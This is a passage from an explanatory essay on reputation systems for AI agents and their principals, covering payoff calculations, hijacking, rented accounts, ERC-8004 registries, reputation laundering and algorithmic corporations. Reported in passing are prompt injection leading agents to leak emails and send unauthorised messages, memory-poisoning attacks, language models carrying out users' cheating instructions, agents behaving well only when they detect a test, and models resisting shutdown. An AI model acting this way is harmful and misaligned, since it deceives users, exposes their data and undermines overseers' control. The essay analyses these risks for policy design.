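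Tirole's other result applies even to a lone principal. If one agent ruins the principal's name, people will initially distrust even the honest agents that the principal later launches under it. The principal then has a reason to abandon the name, which is what inheritance was supposed to prevent.

### The worked example under inheritance

With a separate record, the agent had to lose nine periods of earnings before cheating stopped paying. Under inheritance, the principal loses $300 a period while the name recovers, $100 from the agent and $200 from other work. The immediate gain from cheating is still $700. The loss over n periods is worth

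300 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ) = 5,700 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ).

This comes to $556 for two periods and $813 for three, so three periods of rebuilding are enough.

The advantage shrinks as the principal runs more agents. A principal who will lose the name anyway does best to cheat with every agent at once. With ten agents, the principal gains $7,000 and risks $1,200 a period, so deterring the cheating requires the loss of eight periods of income.

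| Agents under the name | Gain if all cheat at once | Income lost per period | Periods needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $700 | $300 | 3 |
| 2 | $1,400 | $400 | 4 |
| 5 | $3,500 | $700 | 6 |
| 10 | $7,000 | $1,200 | 8 |
| 22 or more | $700 per agent | $100 per agent, plus $200 | 9 |

Each extra agent adds temptation and income in the same proportion as the first. Only the $200 from other work makes the name worth more than the agents are worth separately, and that $200 matters less as the number of agents grows. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (1990), Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston found the same pattern among firms that meet in several markets. If the markets are identical, keeping an agreement is no easier in ten of them than in one.

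Safety therefore depends on how the principal's honest income under the name compares with everything its agents could steal at once, so a platform can't assume that a famous name makes any number of agents safe.

Credit can cause the same trouble with a single agent. If customers trust the principal's name enough to let the agent handle $5,000 instead of $1,000, the gain from cheating rises to $3,500, but the income at risk rises only to $700 a period. The principal must then stand to lose six periods of income, instead of three, for cheating to be unprofitable.

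### When the threat is credible

Putting the whole name at stake deters a principal only if the name is hard to replace. A principal who can open a new personal account today and rebuild their reputation in two periods will lose at most two periods of income, however severely the platform penalizes the old account. Inheritance moves the problem of easily replaced names from the agent to the principal. This helps because people usually have fewer names than agents do and care about them more.

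Somebody also has to carry out the punishment. Customers may not do it, since a person buying postcards has little reason to care that the seller's coding agent insulted a software maintainer. The platform can suspend the whole account instead, but it would lose its commission on the seller's sales, so the threat is least convincing against the principals with the most business.

The principal must also expect to stay in business, even if the agent won't. Someone who plans to retire an agent next week still earns $200 a period from other work under the same name, and losing that for four periods would cost them $705, which is just enough to deter them. Since many agents will exist for only one job, this may be the best practical argument for inheritance. Inheritance also deters more impatient principals, because with $300 a period at stake, the lowest discount factor at which any penalty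 can work drops from 0.875 to 0.70.

Finally, a principal may run risky agents under other names, as MJ Rathbun's principal did. If inheritance is optional, principals who expect trouble will decline it. Strangers can then treat the refusal as a warning, much as buyers in Wernerfelt's model can learn from a firm's decision to use a new brand. But the warning works only if agents without a principal's name get noticeably worse terms, and honest people who want privacy will have to accept those terms too.

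### Hijacked agents

An outsider can take control of an agent and make it misbehave. Language models read instructions and ordinary text through the same channel, so an attacker can plant commands in a web page or document that the agent will read. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) describes tests in which agents handed over 124 emails containing details such as bank account numbers and medical records, after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. In the same tests, agents followed instructions planted in a document that outsiders could edit, and attacked other agents, removed users and sent unauthorised emails.

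Suppose an attacker hijacks the agent in the worked example and takes the $800. If the platform then imposes nine periods without earnings, the innocent principal loses about $2,108 if the agent inherited their reputation, compared with $703 if it had a separate record.

Much of this difference comes from applying a nine-period penalty when three periods would be enough. With three, the innocent principal loses $813. If the platform can't tell a hijacking from a theft, the loss can't fall below $700 in either design, because any penalty that deters a thief costs the victim of a hijacking just as much. Inheritance imposes about the same punishment in less time.

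Inheritance becomes much harsher when ten agents share the principal's name. The platform needs an eight-period penalty to stop all ten from cheating together, but imposing it after a single hijacking costs an innocent principal $7,674. The penalty would work better if it depended on the number of agents that misbehaved. When one agent out of ten steals, a single period without income costs the principal $1,140, which is more than the $700 gain.

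The platform could also investigate. Suppose it clears 90% of the principals whose agents were hijacked, but also clears half of the guilty ones. A thief then expects only half the penalty, so the penalty has to be twice as large. Under inheritance with one agent, a penalty that large takes six periods, and an innocent principal loses $151 on average. With a separate record, it takes 27 periods. A platform can therefore hear excuses more easily when the agent acts under the principal's name, provided that its investigations are much better than guessing. If it believed guilty and innocent principals equally often, the innocent ones would gain nothing from the investigation.

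### Rented accounts

Inheritance makes an established account more valuable to people who didn't earn it. In May 2024 the US Department of Justice announced charges against Oleksandr Didenko, whom it accused of running a website where overseas IT workers could buy or rent accounts on freelance platforms under other people's names. Those workers still had to do the work themselves, but an agent using a rented account can start at once and work day and night, with the benefit of the owner's full history.

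Suppose, in the worked example, that a thief wants to rent an account for one period to steal $800. An owner who earns $100 a period and expects nine periods of punishment would lose $100 now and $703 later, so the rent would have to be more than the thief could steal. An owner who plans to close the account after three more periods would lose only $371 in total and could agree on a rent with the thief. An owner who has already stopped using the account would lose nothing. The accounts for rent will therefore tend to have long, clean histories and owners who have stopped using them or soon will.

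Active owners refuse to rent out their accounts because they would be blamed for what the agent does. That doesn't deter owners of dormant accounts, who have no current business to lose, so a platform should probably let their credit fade. It should also be wary of owners who say that an attacker hijacked the agent, since an owner who rented out the account will say the same. An unexpected pattern of activity might expose a renter on a platform that bans agents, but it is weaker evidence on one that allows them, because automated activity at three in the morning is normal there.

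### How principals behave when machines do the cheating

So far the calculations have assumed that a principal would cheat for money. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) provides the best evidence on how delegation affects people's willingness to cheat. In most of its 13 experiments, participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so a person who rolled a 2 and reported a 6 made four cents by lying.

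The first study randomly assigned 597 people to one of four conditions. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had a machine report for them, and each instructed it differently. One wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls. Another chose whether the machine would learn from example reports that were honest, partly dishonest or always 6. The last set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

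People cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without stating the lie explicitly. About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest. The proportion fell to about 75% with explicit rules, 50% with example data and 15% with the dial. A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and found almost the same pattern among those who did.

In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the writers' own account, and Köbis and colleagues found no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. In this dice game and a later game about declaring taxable income, humans carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about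 95% of them in the dice game and 60% in the tax game. Both kinds of agent overwhelmingly obeyed instructions to be honest.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of them are old by now, so current agents may refuse more or less often. The results for the dial don't depend on how often a model complies, because they measure what people asked for. But the stakes were only a few cents and nobody had a reputation to lose, so the experiments can't show how many people would have turned the dial toward profit if the result had gone on their own record.

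The experiments give a platform a good reason not to demand proof that the principal ordered the misconduct. That rule would catch the person who wrote "report a 6 whatever you roll" and excuse the person who set the dial to maximum profit, although both wanted the same thing. It would also encourage principals to give vaguer instructions. But the experiments don't support assuming that every principal of a misbehaving agent is guilty. No outsider was trying to hijack the machines, and real tasks leave far more room for honest misunderstanding than dice do.

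A smaller experiment gives another reason to put the principal's reputation at stake. Köbis and colleagues let principals choose an agent after seeing its past reports. The principals preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A public record of cheating warns customers, but it can also attract principals who want an agent that cheats. They will think harder about choosing that agent if its record becomes their own.

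### When responsible principals fade away

All of this requires a principal who can be found and who has some control. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that such principals are becoming rarer, as part of a wider case against giving agents reputations at all. They call this principal erosion and describe three levels of it. At the first level, an identifiable operator runs the agent and can bear the consequences. At the second, agents hand work to other agents, and the human at the far end takes the blame for things they barely understood or controlled. At the third, nobody is left to blame, for example because another agent created the agent or because its owner abandoned it while it was still running.

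Hu and colleagues expect the web to move toward the second and third levels. They cite agents on blockchains that control their own money as an existing example, though they don't estimate how common these are.

Agency law, the body of law about people who act on behalf of others, addresses at least part of this. Among humans, a principal can be responsible for what an agent does even without having foreseen it. As Cheong and colleagues explain, a principal bears the consequences of what an agent does within its authority, including mistakes and decisions that the principal would not have made. The law already handles long chains by treating each link as a separate pair of principal and agent. If a company hires a contractor who hires a subcontractor, responsibility can pass back one link at a time.

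This works because a human in the middle of the chain can also be sued or lose clients. Cheong and colleagues point out that an AI agent in that position has no assets or freedom to lose, so responsibility has to pass to the next person in the chain. They doubt that the old rules fit. The law assumes that one principal directs one agent, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer who built the software around it and the user who typed the request. The user can't see or change most of this. Cheong and colleagues cite a study of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. If a shopping agent does that because its developer told it to, the customer is more wronged than at fault.

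In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) is more hopeful about agency law as a source of principles. But Kolt warns that its usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail with agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret, and argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and hold somebody liable for their actions.

At the second level, the objection is mainly about fairness. A platform can still hold the person whose account started the chain responsible for the misconduct, and it has a strong reason to. If principals were blamed less for agents further down the chain, they could escape blame by adding another agent, just as participants in the dice experiments avoided lying explicitly by using the dial. But penalties should fall more heavily on the developer when the developer caused the problem, since a user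 can only respond by switching to another product.

The third level limits this approach because an agent without a principal has no name to inherit. A platform that controls entry can require a current principal for every account and suspend agents whose principals disappear, but an open blockchain can't. Hu and colleagues discuss a proposal by Arbel and others for "algorithmic corporations", human-owned companies that AI systems would run and that could hold property and be sued. Such a company could serve as the missing principal, but its name would deter misconduct only if it had a business worth losing and wasn't just another identity that anyone could replace for a small fee.

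### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over Comet tested who is acting when an agent works inside a customer's account. According to Smith, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store, and repeated this after the launch. In November 2025, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

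Amazon won the first round against Perplexity on 9 March 2026, when Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports. Chesney found that customers had given permission but Amazon had not. She relied on a 2016 case in which a court held a company liable for messages it caused to be sent through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop.

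The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August. The hacking law punishes "whoever" gains access to a computer without permission, and Smith wrote for the court that the Assistant is a tool and not a person. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so it was the customer who gained access, with the Assistant's help. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

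The ruling is narrow. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other kinds of law, and whether the answer would change if Perplexity exercised more control. It also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through the terms its customers accept.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by Perplexity's own servers. Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

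Amazon had begun to block Muse, Meta's personal agent, the evening before. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Customers who send Muse to the store now get a message that "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use".

That message attributes the breach to the customer. That resembles inheritance, as does the court's finding that the customer is the one who gains access. If Amazon went further and closed accounts, as Meta allegedly did to a man who used an agent, customers could lose years of account history because of a decision the developer made. A Comet user can stop the Assistant from buying the wrong lamp, but can't control whether Perplexity makes the Assistant identify itself.

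## Giving each agent a reputation of its own

A customer who loses an Amazon account because of a decision by Perplexity might reasonably want Amazon to judge the agent separately. A platform that keeps a separate record for each agent doesn't have to find out who each one acts for, but it must decide what counts as the same agent from one day to the next, which can be harder.

### What an identifier refers to

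*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early design. It starts from the tail number of an aircraft, which lets a regulator look up the incidents and repairs of a particular Boeing 747. An AI system's ID would similarly contain a unique string of characters, called an identifier, along with a set of attributes. Attributes are any facts that could help somebody decide whether to deal with the system, such as past incidents, test results and safety certificates.

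The identifier would refer to an instance, which in the simplest case is one user's chat session. One part of the identifier stands for the system and the other for the instance. If a company changes the model behind its chatbot, the system part changes. If someone trains the model further on their own data, the new version gets a new system part that links to the old one. A user who saves a session and reloads it keeps the same identifier, because earlier incidents may still help predict what the instance will do. If the session splits into two branches, each branch gets its own identifier and a link to its ancestor.

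Such links would help investigators when agents create other agents. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that creates several sub-agents to make scam phone calls. If the phone company demands an ID from every caller, investigators can follow the links from any sub-agent to the original agent and its user. The user could break the trail by copying the instructions into a new session by hand, or leave no trail by running the agents without a company that issues IDs. A scammer could also borrow somebody else's ID.

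A chat session seldom lasts long enough to earn a reputation, so Chan and colleagues would first attach incident histories to whole systems. They would consider histories for individual instances if instances started lasting longer.

### One agent's registration, job and rating

ERC-8004, a standard for registries on Ethereum, gives each agent a lasting record. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published the first draft of the standard in August 2025, and a timeline on Giri's personal blog dates the launch to 29 January 2026.

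Suppose a principal deploys an agent that translates contracts. To register it, the principal sends one transaction to the identity registry. The registry creates a token, which is a unique entry that one account owns, and gives it the next free number, say 22. The token links to a file in which the principal describes the agent and lists the addresses where clients can reach it. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026), documentation from a company that sells blockchain services, recommends that the principal keep two keys. One key controls the token and is used to transfer it or edit the file. The other signs the agent's everyday work, and the principal can replace it if somebody steals it.

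A law firm finds agent 22 in the registry, contacts it and sends it a contract to translate. The job and the payment take place outside the registries. The firm then submits a rating to the reputation registry. In an earlier text of the standard from Ethereum, the rating is a score from 0 to 100, with optional tags and a link to a file that can hold more detail, such as proof of payment. The current version also accepts other measurements, such as response times, according to a second documentation page from QuickNode (2026). The firm can later withdraw its rating, and anyone can attach a response to it, for example to show that the firm received a refund.

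Under the earlier version, a client could rate an agent only if the agent had authorised it, normally when accepting the job. This kept out strangers, but a principal could still hire its own agent from a second account and give it full marks. In the version now in use, any account can rate any agent, according to the developer platform Alchemy. This stops a principal from silencing an unhappy client by withholding authorisation, but it also lets a competitor leave bad ratings without buying anything.

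The standard also describes a validation registry. The agent asks an independent validator to check a piece of work, perhaps by redoing it with money at stake, and the validator posts a result between 0 and 100. The standard lets others decide how to reward validators and punish false results. This registry may be less widely available, since Base, one of the blockchains that use the standard, lists only the identity and reputation registries in its documentation, *ERC-8004 Agent Registry*.

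The next client can ask the registry for the number of ratings and their average. Ethereum's text includes a warning that sybils can distort both figures unless the client counts only reviewers it has reason to trust. That may take some work, because most ratings come from ordinary accounts and few from other agents, according to *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*

### What a separate record gets right

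The law firm wants to know whether agent 22 translates well, and the agent's own ratings are much better evidence of that than its principal's record. Rating each agent separately also reveals weak agents that their principal's average would obscure.

If each agent has its own reputation and one ruins a contract, the principal's other agents can keep their clients. This makes it less risky for a principal to try something new, and it limits the damage when an attacker hijacks an agent.

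But sometimes one agent's failure should count against the others. If agents 22 to 31 are copies of one another and agent 22 starts inventing clauses, the other nine clean records will mislead clients. The IDs that Chan and colleagues propose can link an incident to the system as well as to the instance, so they handle this better than ERC-8004 ratings do.

People may not keep agents' reputations separate either. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis tested whether blame for one AI spreads to others. In their first experiment, 720 participants received a description of bad behaviour by either a chatbot or a human assistant. They thought worse of the offender and of that kind of assistant in general, and the effect was about the same for chatbots and humans. In the second experiment, with 684 participants, the offender had a name and was described simply as an AI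 or a human. This time, blame spread to other AIs but not to other humans.

A registry also gives an agent a name, and this experiment suggests that a name may not be enough to protect other agents. But the evidence is indirect, because the second experiment changed the description as well as adding a name, and participants made moral judgements about AIs in general rather than choosing whom to hire. A client who can look up nine clean records may distinguish more carefully between agents.

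### Whether an agent can have a reputation

Hu and colleagues think separate records for agents are a mistake. They compare rating an agent to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, because the score belongs to one name but different personalities may act under it. They consider agents a harder case because the person at least has one body.

They list eight conditions that a reputation system depends on and argue that agents meet none of them. Their case is strong for some conditions, but a principal or platform could meet several of the others on the agent's behalf.

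| Condition | Why agents fail it, according to Hu and colleagues | Who could meet it instead |
|---|---|---|
| The identity persists | Any part of the agent can change while the name stays the same | The platform, in part, by recording changes |
| Past behaviour predicts future behaviour | Models drift, and providers update them without notice | The platform, in part, by testing new versions |
| The same parties meet repeatedly | A different agent may answer under the old name | The principal, while the name earns money |
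| Both sides remember | Operators can wipe or edit the agent's memory | The principal and the registry |
| Others can observe the conduct | An agent may behave well only when it detects a test | Clients, who see only part of it |
| Punishment hurts | The agent doesn't experience the loss | The principal, who loses income |
| A new identity is costly | A copy takes seconds to make | The platform, by charging or checking principals |
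| Others learn from the punishment | Agents don't learn from what happens to other agents | Other principals |

Hu and colleagues describe punishing an agent with a "virtual jail", in which somebody writes into its context that it has been punished. The agent may produce remorseful text, but the lesson disappears when the context resets, which is a good reason not to expect the agent to reform. This matters less for deterrence, because the agent in the worked example doesn't need to fear anything. Its principal collects the fees and would not want to lose them. Hu and colleagues reply that responsible principals are disappearing, but a bad record can still hurt any principal who profits from the agent's name.

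Language-model agents can also respond to one another's reputations, whether or not they feel anything. In the RepuNet simulations, agents form opinions of one another from direct dealings and gossip, and can stop dealing with those they distrust. Cooperation lasted, although without a reputation system, groups of such agents can stop cooperating altogether. Hu and colleagues accept that RepuNet works, but note that its agents have lasting identities and stable configurations, and that nobody tries to manipulate them. RepuNet therefore can't show how reputation would work on an open platform, where a principal could replace the model behind a name overnight.

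That possibility is the strongest part of their case. They compare an agent to the Ship of Theseus, the philosophers' example of a ship whose planks are all replaced over time, and argue that current schemes identify only the ship's name. Agent 22's registration shows its description and where to reach it, but clients can't use the registration to verify which model or instructions the agent uses. An AI developer raised the same objection when *ERC-8004* was discussed on the Ethereum Magicians forum.

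Hu and colleagues conclude that an agent's score is "systematically misleading", not merely imprecise. That seems too strong as a general claim. If a restaurant changes its chef but keeps its name, its old reviews are still somewhat useful, partly because an owner who wants to keep customers has a reason to hire a competent replacement. Agents can change faster and less visibly, so their old ratings deserve less weight, but a principal with a profitable name has the same reason to be careful. The score is most likely to mislead when the principal has decided to exploit it.

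### Three ways to launder a record

A principal can exploit an agent's record by changing its configuration. Agent 22 might earn 500 good ratings with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one, while new clients still see the old ratings. Hu and colleagues call this config-swap laundering and note that the same thing routinely happens without bad intent, because providers update the models that agents run on. The principal may not notice the update.

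Clean-slate laundering is their name for whitewashing, which costs almost nothing when the principal can simply start a fresh instance.

In fork laundering, somebody copies a trusted agent and modifies the copy. They don't need the original files, because researchers have shown that a model trained on another model's answers can learn to imitate it. Hu and colleagues argue that the copy borrows credibility by behaving like the original. A registry seems fairly well protected against this, since a client who looks up the copy will find a new agent with no ratings. Fork laundering should work better on clients who recognise the product and don't check the registry.

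Agents can also earn a good record quickly. Hu and colleagues describe "speed washing", in which an agent completes many small jobs within hours and then exploits the resulting score on one valuable job. A platform can make this harder by showing what the earlier jobs were worth, because five hundred honest jobs at $2 each are weak evidence that an agent will be honest on a $1,000 job.

### Tying the record to the configuration

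Hu and colleagues suggest cryptographically tying an agent's identity to its configuration. Any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset the reputation. The principal could keep the configuration secret and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the agent is running the registered version.

They acknowledge the problem of deciding how finely to define a configuration. An agent that remembers its clients changes its memory with every job. If each change counts as a new configuration, agent 22 never has a record longer than one job. If it doesn't, an attacker can alter the agent's behaviour through its memory without affecting the record. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that used only ordinary queries to plant false memories in agents, with a 98.2% success rate.

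Resets would also discourage maintenance. Suppose every new version of the agent in the worked example earns nothing for nine periods. An upgrade then costs the principal $703 and pays for itself only if it permanently raises the agent's fees by at least 59%. A security fix usually doesn't raise fees, so the principal would have a strong reason to leave the agent vulnerable.

If the record belonged to the configuration alone, anyone who obtained the configuration could claim the record. A thief could run an exact copy of agent 22, show clients its excellent history, take payment in advance and deliver nothing. The configuration is good evidence of how well an agent translates, but it doesn't guarantee that the person who controls the payments is honest.

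It is probably better to keep one record for the name and mark every version change in it. A client might see 480 good jobs under the old version and 20 under the new one. All 500 are evidence about the principal's honesty, but the client should judge translation quality mainly from the last 20, or from a new test. Even this depends on knowing when the version changes. A dishonest principal may conceal a change, and one who rents a model from another company may not hear about it.

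### The worked example with a spare identity

Marking versions doesn't stop a principal from moving to another name. In the worked example, it took nine periods of rebuilding to make honest work, worth $2,000, more profitable than stealing $800.

That calculation assumed that the principal would start building the new name after the theft. But the principal could register agents 22 and 23 on the same day, use agent 22 for business and let agent 23 build up an acceptable history in the background. When agent 22 steals, agent 23 takes over in the next period. With the discount factor of 0.95, cheating is then worth

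800 + 0.95 × 2,000 = 2,700.

The principal is $700 better off than it would be with honest work, and a longer probation for new names wouldn't remove that gain once the spare was ready. Probation deterred theft because the agent earned nothing while it waited, but agent 23 can wait while agent 22 is still earning. A principal with ten identities at different stages of probation could steal $800 in every period.

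The platform could make it expensive to build a history. A principal who starts a spare today can steal in the spare's ninth period and switch to the spare in the tenth. The extra $700 from the theft is worth $464 today, so each of the nine periods would have to cost about $63 to make the plan unprofitable. Honest newcomers would pay this too. And once a principal has a spare, what it cost is already spent and no longer discourages the theft.

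This assumes that the principal has only enough customers for one agent. If agent 23 could find its own $1,000 of business each period, it would already be earning $100, and the principal would lose that income by using it as a replacement. Spare identities are therefore most dangerous in crowded markets, where a new agent can easily build a history but has trouble finding more work.

### Registries that let owners sell an identity

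A thief who didn't prepare a spare identity could buy one. ERC-8004 identities are transferable tokens, and the ratings stay with the token when it changes hands. In the first draft, De Rossi and colleagues mentioned transferable identities only as a possible future direction. QuickNode explains that the designers rejected non-transferable tokens because owners sometimes have good reasons to transfer them, such as selling a business along with its agents.

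*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models a market in which firms buy and sell their names. A firm's name is its only asset, and customers can't see when the name changes owners. Names are always traded in this model, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. If only good firms bought them, customers would pay generously for the services of any firm with a good name, so bad firms would want to buy one too.

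In the worked example, a bad buyer could outbid a good one. An honest newcomer would pay up to $740 for an established name, because the nine-period probation costs that much. Somebody who wants to steal $800 and disappear would pay up to $800.

On the other hand, an owner who can sell a name has a reason to keep it clean until the sale. A principal who is about to retire an agent would normally gain $700 by stealing. If the principal could sell the clean name next period for $740, which is worth $703 today, honesty would be slightly more profitable. Tadelis analyses this effect in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, where names that can be sold outlive their owners.

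It is unclear how much this helps in practice. Filipovich (2000) found that, in several model economies with poorly informed buyers, trade in names didn't improve outcomes and could make them worse. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, found that high-quality firms are more likely to be able to sell their names when they retire, but that the trade can reduce what they earn from a good reputation before then. On a registry, a departing owner could also steal on the last day and sell the name before the bad ratings arrive.

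Unlike in Tadelis's model, anyone can see when an ERC-8004 token moves to another account. The registry also clears the agent's working key on transfer, so the new owner must authorise another. Clients could treat every transferred identity as new. That would protect them from thieves who buy names openly, but also destroy the resale value that gives a departing owner a reason to behave.

Owners can also sell an identity secretly by handing over the key to the account that holds the token. A proposed extension to the standard, *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, would make the tokens impossible to transfer, but it couldn't stop owners from selling the key. The buyer would have to trust the seller not to keep a copy of the key, which should at least lower the price.

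A reasonable compromise is to show the date of each transfer and whether the configuration changed with it. If a buyer keeps running the same version of agent 22, the old ratings are still useful evidence of how well it translates, but not of whether the buyer is honest.

### A company run by AIs

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, agree that agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish, but they think the law could still give them lasting identities. They distinguish thin from thick identity. Thin identity links an AI's actions to a human who may have to answer for them. Thick identity divides the AIs themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the unit that misbehaved.

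Arbel and colleagues think thin identity isn't enough, because a principal who had to check every decision would gain little by delegating. If a shop employee commits murder, the law punishes the employee and not just the employer, who may have had no way to prevent it. Arbel and colleagues want similar leverage over an AI. Their argument is practical and doesn't require the AI to be conscious or to feel the punishment.

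To show why such penalties must follow the AIs' goals, they imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna takes the blame for everything and Betty doesn't care about her, Betty has no reason to behave. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, punishing only one won't deter them, because the other can still succeed. Ten copies of a translation agent could resemble either pair, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

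The algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is supposed to make this unnecessary. A public register lists its human owner. An AI manager holds the company's cryptographic key and can issue limited passes to other AIs, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. Whatever an AI does with a valid pass counts as the company's act, so the company can't escape blame by claiming that the AI went rogue.

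Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to respond to penalties because of what they call the resource constraint thesis. Almost any goal takes money to pursue, and an AI can't run without computing power. If the A-corp holds these resources and a court can seize them, a competent AI manager has a reason to obey the law, even if it doesn't care about the law for its own sake. It also has a reason to give important passes only to AIs that share its goals, because any other AI could spend the company's money on something else. A-corps that get this wrong will tend to run out of money and disappear, and those that survive should behave like single agents with consistent goals.

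This would answer part of Hu and colleagues' objection. If an A-corp replaces its manager with another model, the company keeps its debts and bank balance, and the new model has the same reason as the old one to protect what is left.

The argument works only if AIs take future penalties into account. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation that shows language models changing their choices as legal penalties change. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which models failed to learn stable strategies from repeated games, but a model can respond to a penalty described in its instructions without having learned from past ones.

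It is more doubtful that the AI's goals will last long enough. An agent whose only goal is to translate one contract has no use for the company's money once it finishes. What a model treats as its own survival also seems to depend on how the prompt is worded. Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which models that sometimes resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt described them as the only copy. This suggests that some models take the existence of copies into account, but behavior that a single sentence in a prompt can change is an unreliable basis for a legal identity.

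The human owner is a bigger problem. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner who dislikes how the AI spends the money could take it all out as dividends and close the company. An AI that expects this has less reason to protect the company's assets. Arbel and colleagues also favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose only what they have invested. In the worked example, a company could pay its owner $100 every period, then steal $800 and pay that out too, leaving nothing for a court to seize. Courts can sometimes make owners pay when a company had too little capital or was a cover for fraud, but that penalty works by deterring a human, and thin identity would have been enough for that.

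The survival of the fittest companies is not much comfort either, since an A-corp that cheats undetected will grow faster than an honest one.

Arbel and colleagues don't expect everyone to adopt A-corps voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no chance to check who ran it, and some customers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. So they think the law should eventually require AI agents to act through a registered A-corp when dealing with the public.

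Even then, one owner could set up many A-corps. Arbel and colleagues expect registration fees and capital requirements to limit the number, and point out that AT&T hasn't divided itself into millions of subsidiaries. But AT&T would have to pay people to run them, whereas AI managers might run a hundred small companies cheaply, including a few that exist only to build a clean history. The public register would at least show that the same person owned all hundred, which ERC-8004 can't do if the owner registers each agent from a different account.

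## Counting all of one principal's agents as a single party

Someone who owns a hundred agents can use them to give a friend's shop a hundred good reviews, even if each agent has an honest record. A platform that counts by principal would treat all hundred reviews as one person's opinion.

### Banning agents, ignoring their votes or sharing one voice

A platform that worries about sybils can ban agents. It can instead let them post, buy and review, but leave their votes and ratings out of the totals. Or it can give each principal one allowance shared by all its agents, so that each of fifty agents has a fiftieth of a vote.

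Suppose a seller of used phones runs fifty agents, and each gives the seller five stars. Ten independent buyers give an average of two stars. The plain average is

(50 × 5 + 10 × 2) / 60 = 4.5.

If the seller's agents share one voice, the average is

(1 × 5 + 10 × 2) / 11 ≈ 2.3.

A ban, or a rule that ignores agents' ratings, lowers the seller's rating to 2.0. That is the best result here, because sellers shouldn't rate themselves at all, and a platform that knows who owns the fifty agents should discard all their reviews. But if the ten buyers had also used agents to choose the phones, check them on arrival and write the reviews, either policy would leave the seller with no rating.

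The stricter policies also give honest people a reason to hide their agents. Under a shared allowance, someone with a single shopping agent loses nothing by declaring it. The phone seller still has a strong incentive to hide fifty agents, but the platform has fewer hidden agents to search through if honest people declare theirs.

The seller can also get around a shared allowance by appearing to be several principals.

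| Principals the seller appears to be | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 4.5 |

Under this policy, a seller gains nothing from extra agents, but it gains as much from extra principals as it once did from extra agents. The policy therefore works only if the platform can tell principals apart.

### Why strangers can't prove that they are separate

A platform can't tell which agents belong to the same principal just by questioning them. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which gave the problem its name, shows why. It discusses peer-to-peer systems, which might store copies of a file on several strangers' computers in case one fails or cheats. The copies are no protection if all the strangers are really the same person.

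In Douceur's model, computers exchange messages over a shared network and have no information about one another beyond what the messages contain. An honest participant presents one identity, while a dishonest one presents as many as it can. Without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, two participants can directly prove that they are distinct only by doing something together that a single participant couldn't do.

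A computational puzzle is one such test. The examiner sends each identity a different random number and asks for two more numbers. When all three are joined and put through a scrambling function, the result must end in a certain number of zeros. The only known method is trial and error, so each answer takes a predictable amount of computing. The examiner can also test storage by asking each identity to hold a large file and later requesting random pieces of it.

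Douceur proves four limits on what such tests can achieve:

- The test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. Someone with a hundred times that participant's resources can therefore pass as a hundred people.
- The examiner has to test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise one computer can pass under one name, then use the same computing power to pass under the next, without end.
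- If the system admits anyone whom ten existing members vouch for, an attacker who gets ten identities past the test can vouch for any number of others.
- Even a weak attacker can exploit members who run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest members and a rule that requires ten vouchers, the attacker can show a different identity to each group of ten in turn and end up with 100.

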